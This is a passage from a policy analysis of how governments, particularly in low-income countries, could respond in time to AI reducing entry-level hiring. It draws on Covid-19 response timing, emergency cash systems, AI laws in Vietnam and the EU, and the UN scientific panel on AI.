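Governments can pay out cash much faster if the systems for doing so already exist. Togo launched Novissi, an emergency payment scheme for informal workers, in April 2020, about a month after its first confirmed case of Covid-19. The World Bank notes that this was possible only because mobile money was already widespread. Brazil passed a law for emergency payments on 2 April that year and made the first payments a week later, partly by using its existing register of poor households. Building such systems from nothing takes years. Rwanda's EjoHeza, a savings scheme that people can join by phone and keep when they change jobs, took five years to reach 3 million savers.

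The table subtracts these times from the three starting points above. A negative number means that the measure arrives too late.

| Measure | Months needed | Lag 12, detection 33 | Lag 24, detection 12 | Lag 42, detection 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency cash through an existing payment system | 1 | −22 | 11 | 29 |
| Vietnam's AI law, consultation to force | 5 | −26 | 7 | 25 |
| Vietnam's AI law, consultation to first deadline for existing systems | 17 | −38 | −5 | 13 |
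| England's computing curriculum, announcement to first lesson | 32 | −53 | −20 | −2 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to force | 39 | −60 | −27 | −9 |
| Rwanda's savings scheme, launch to 3 million savers | 60 | −81 | −48 | −30 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to power to fine makers of general-purpose models | 63 | −84 | −51 | −33 |

If the lag is two years, governments have time only to pay out emergency cash and to pass a law as fast as Vietnam did, and that law would not yet apply to systems already in use. Even on the most favourable figures, the first lesson under the new curriculum would come two months too late, and the first graduates a decade too late. The real delays are longer than those in the table, because governments usually argue for months before they propose anything.

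### Long lags and weak governments

The countries with the longest lags tend to have the least capacity to act during them. In a survey of data protection regulators, 43% of those in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budget was adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. The World Bank also found that about 10% of low-income countries have a dedicated AI agency, compared with 39% of high-income countries. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

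An agency or a strategy is weak evidence of capacity, since a government can create either without giving it the money to change anything. Rich countries struggle with enforcement too. Italy's data protection regulator fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €20 million, but Italy has not managed to enforce the fine.

Support for people who lose their jobs is weakest in the countries where it would matter most. Three in four people in low-income countries would receive no benefits if they lost their job, and 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection. Many existing schemes tie benefits to a stable job with one employer. If AI's main effect is that firms hire fewer beginners, as it seems to be in the United States, these schemes would not help the beginners who can't find work, because they never had a job that would qualify them for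 benefits.

The World Bank estimates that about 43 million workers in poorer countries are highly exposed to AI and lack the means to use it well. It puts this at about 10% of employment there. That can't be the share of the whole workforce, because 43 million is less than 3% of the 1.6 billion workers without cover, so the percentage probably refers to a narrower group of countries or firms. The group is still small enough that a well-targeted programme would probably be affordable, if a government could find the people who needed it.

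Poorer countries also have fewer seats in the bodies where officials hear about problems early. Seven rich countries belong to all seven of the main international AI initiatives outside the UN, and 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, belong to none. Financial regulators in poorer countries learned how to start mobile money partly by meeting the Kenyan officials who had done it, but most governments have no similar way to learn about AI.

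### Dependence on foreign companies

A follower's government may also need the cooperation of a company it can't control. In 2025 a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer and data protection law, and Meta responded that it might leave the country. The Philippines had more success in January 2026, when it used a 2012 cybercrime law to block the chatbot Grok over sexual images. It lifted the block five days later, after Grok's maker, xAI, added safeguards.

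Market size probably doesn't explain the difference, since Nigeria has about twice as many people. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok at about the same time, and adding a filter is cheaper than changing how a company collects data. Small countries therefore have more influence when several act together and ask for something specific. Australian and British regulators investigated Clearview AI jointly for the same reason.

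In responding to AI's effects on jobs, governments depend on others mostly for information. They rely on Microsoft and Anthropic for figures on how people in their countries use AI, and each company decides what to publish. Nigeria can't work out its own usage lag from these figures. The United Nations panel argues that the economic effects of AI will stay hard to measure unless countries update their statistics and AI developers give them better access to data.

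Trade agreements can make this worse because many recent ones stop governments from demanding to see a company's source code or algorithms. The World Bank advises negotiators to insist on an exception for enforcing the law.

### What governments did with Italy's warning

Covid-19 is a good test of whether governments act on another country's experience, because the harm was obvious and other countries had strong reason to expect it. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. Italy found its first large cluster of cases on 21 February and locked down the whole country on 9 March, when it had counted 463 deaths.

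By the counts published at the time, France reached that number of deaths about 11 days after Italy, and Britain about 16 days after. France locked down 8 days after Italy and Britain 14 days after. France therefore acted about three days earlier in its epidemic than Italy had, and Britain about two days earlier, although both had watched Italian hospitals fill up for weeks. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2025 that locking down a week sooner would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate comes from a model, but even if the true number were much smaller, locking down sooner would have saved many lives.

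Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, studied when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted measures such as closing schools and cancelling public events. Almost 80% of these very different countries adopted the same measures within two weeks in March 2020. The researchers concluded that governments in a severe crisis follow what other governments do. Stronger democracies reacted more slowly but were more influenced by other countries' decisions.

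Governments were therefore paying more attention to each other's policies than to conditions in each other's hospitals. Officials may find it easier to defend a measure that neighbouring countries have already taken than one based on a forecast. Countries also copied Australia's minimum age for social media before its results were known. If one large country announces a programme for young workers displaced by AI, others may follow within months, whether or not their own young people are losing jobs.

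Governments can also do harm by copying a policy quickly. India locked down on 24 March 2020 with four hours' notice, when it had found roughly 500 cases. Millions of migrant workers lost their income at once, and many walked home to their villages. The lockdown may have delayed the epidemic, but it was designed for countries where most workers have contracts and savings, and it did far more harm in India, where most have neither.

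South Korea used its time better because it had done much of the work beforehand. After a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, it changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. They approved the first Covid-19 test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after the country's first case.

Governments would probably respond to lost entry-level jobs more slowly than they did to Covid-19. Hospitals reported deaths every day, while a shortage of entry-level jobs appears as a gap between two lines on a chart, and economists dispute the cause of that gap.

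### Acting early or waiting

Suppose a government can act now or wait until it knows whether the harm will reach it. Let p be the probability that it will, K the cost of a measure that turns out to be unnecessary, and D the extra damage if the government waits and the harm does come. Acting now is better when

p × D > (1 − p) × K

If the harm has a 40% chance of arriving, acting now is worthwhile as long as the cost wasted if it doesn't arrive would be less than two-thirds of the damage from delay if it does. At a 10% chance, the wasted cost has to be less than a ninth of that damage. This rule assumes that waiting will settle whether the harm is coming. If the evidence will be as unclear in two years as it is now, waiting gains little.

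For entry-level jobs, p is hard to estimate because the American and Nordic results differ widely. The World Bank finds that job displacement after ChatGPT was much stronger in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. Those findings lower p for a poor country, at least for now.

Acting on a warning that proves wrong can waste a lot of money. Economists found no lasting fall in Finland, so if its government had acted on the American study and paid firms to hire graduates into exposed jobs, it would mostly have subsidised jobs that firms were going to fill anyway. Such a subsidy can also be hard to end, because the firms that receive it will lobby to keep it. The World Bank recommends writing an end date into any help for displaced workers.

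Countries that copy AI rules early also lose the main advantage of being late, which is seeing what worked elsewhere. By mid-2026, six economies outside the EU had passed general AI laws, including Kazakhstan, South Korea and Vietnam, which sort systems by risk in much the same way as the EU. *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Vietnam's state news agency VNA, reports that the drafters drew on EU and Korean models for the safeguards. Because the EU has since postponed its own rules, Vietnam's first deadline for existing high-risk systems, in March 2027, now comes nine months before the European one, so Vietnam won't be able to see first whether the European approach works.

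Nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of such a law either. One think tank estimated that the AI Act could cost the EU economy €31 billion, but the researchers whose work it used said it had misread their numbers. The World Bank also warns about governments adopting another country's best practice when they can't enforce it. Companies then pay for the paperwork while the public gets little protection.

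Even so, the World Bank recommends precaution because AI's benefits take time to appear, its harms can spread quickly, and public trust is slow to return after a disaster. In the Netherlands, false accusations of childcare benefit fraud, based on an algorithm, affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign. The case for precaution is strong when a government uses AI to judge its own citizens, because the harm is severe and the government can avoid it by delaying the system or not using it. The case is much weaker for entry-level jobs, where firms decide whether to use AI and the size of the harm is uncertain.

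But delay also harms young people. Someone who leaves university in 2027 and finds no suitable job can't start again as a new graduate in 2030. The best measures for them are therefore ones a government can introduce now and would not regret if the forecast proved wrong.

### Steps that help under any forecast

Some measures cost little if AI never reduces hiring, or are worth having for other reasons.

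| Step | If entry-level jobs fall | If they don't | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly data on hiring by age and occupation | The government sees the fall within months | It can still spot ordinary slumps | Leaves out informal workers |
| A register of households and a way to pay them by phone | Cash arrives within weeks | It works for floods and epidemics too | Misses people without a phone or signal |
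| Benefits that stay with workers when they change jobs | People keep their cover while they look for work | It helps informal and gig workers | Takes years to enrol people |
| Using existing consumer and data protection law | Officials can act against some AI products in days | It costs little | Doesn't cover job losses |

Monthly job data would shorten the longest delay in a government's response. Norway's AI jobs dashboard is only about three months behind events. A government with such data needs evidence from the lead country only to decide where to look, not to establish that AI is reducing jobs. For now, the place to look is young people's first office jobs.

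In poor countries, payroll and tax records leave out most workers because most jobs are informal. This gap matters less for AI than for most labour problems, since the office jobs most exposed to AI are also the most likely to appear in the records. A country with a few thousand formal employers could start with the records of the largest hundred.

The World Bank goes further and suggests that benefits should begin automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold set in advance. One of its proposed triggers is a sharp rise in unemployment claims in an occupation. That would miss graduates who were never hired, and in many poor countries almost nobody can claim unemployment benefits. A fall in the number of young people hired would be a better trigger. Data on job adverts are available sooner, but in Sweden adverts fell about twice as much after interest rates rose as after ChatGPT's release,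 so using them as a trigger would often start payments in an ordinary downturn. That may be acceptable, since young people need help in a downturn too.

The best evidence for automatic triggers comes from food aid. Several programmes now send cash when a forecast predicts drought or crop failure, before families run out of food. The United Nations panel reports that in 12 countries such early payments seem to have helped households eat more varied food and skip fewer meals. The World Bank points to gains in Niger, but the study it cites tested business grants and coaching for poor households, so it doesn't show that automatic timing helped. Drought is also easier to forecast than hiring, because satellites can measure rain and crops everywhere.

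Help for young people is unlikely to be wasted, however AI affects employment. The World Bank expects 1.2 billion people in emerging markets to reach working age over the next decade and only about 420 million new jobs. AI could somewhat widen or narrow that gap of nearly 800 million, but it would have to create an implausible number of jobs to close it.

### Shared warning bodies

Two international bodies now collect evidence on AI for governments. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio and colleagues published its second edition in February 2026, with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations. The report covers jobs but focuses mostly on dangers from the most capable systems, and it makes no specific policy recommendations.

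The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, according to Onmanorama (2026), an Indian news site. Its 40 members come from every region and include researchers from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Uganda and Pakistan. Its co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and at least two other experts work on both, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent groups would be. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, and the panel describes evidence without telling governments what to do.

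The panel launched its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and presented it to governments in Geneva the following week. At the launch, the UN Secretary-General told governments "Do not wait" and added, "We can no longer say we did not know" (United Nations, 2026).

On jobs, the panel's own evidence supports less confidence than that. Its report contrasts a relative fall of roughly 15% in the employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But the Danish result covers workers of all ages, and young Danes, like young Americans, saw a relative fall in employment in exposed jobs. A minister relying on this comparison might conclude that Danish-style institutions protect young workers, which the data do not show.

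More usefully, the panel points out that most studies cover rich countries, large firms and formal work, and that policy based on them may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Governments in Africa and South Asia therefore have a reason to collect their own figures before copying programmes from elsewhere.

The panel is also slow compared with the lags. Its report came out 11 months after the first American payroll study, about as long as the usage lag in most rich countries. Mila, the Canadian institute that Bengio founded, reports that the next annual report will inform a second meeting of governments in New York in May 2027. The panel can issue shorter briefs between annual reports, and it has named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as possible subjects, but not jobs.

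Governments also have no duty to send the panel warnings. International health rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of finding an outbreak that could become an international emergency, but no comparable rule makes a government report that its software firms have stopped hiring graduates or that a chatbot has harmed children. Neither AI body collects monthly hiring figures, so each country has to find the others' data for itself.
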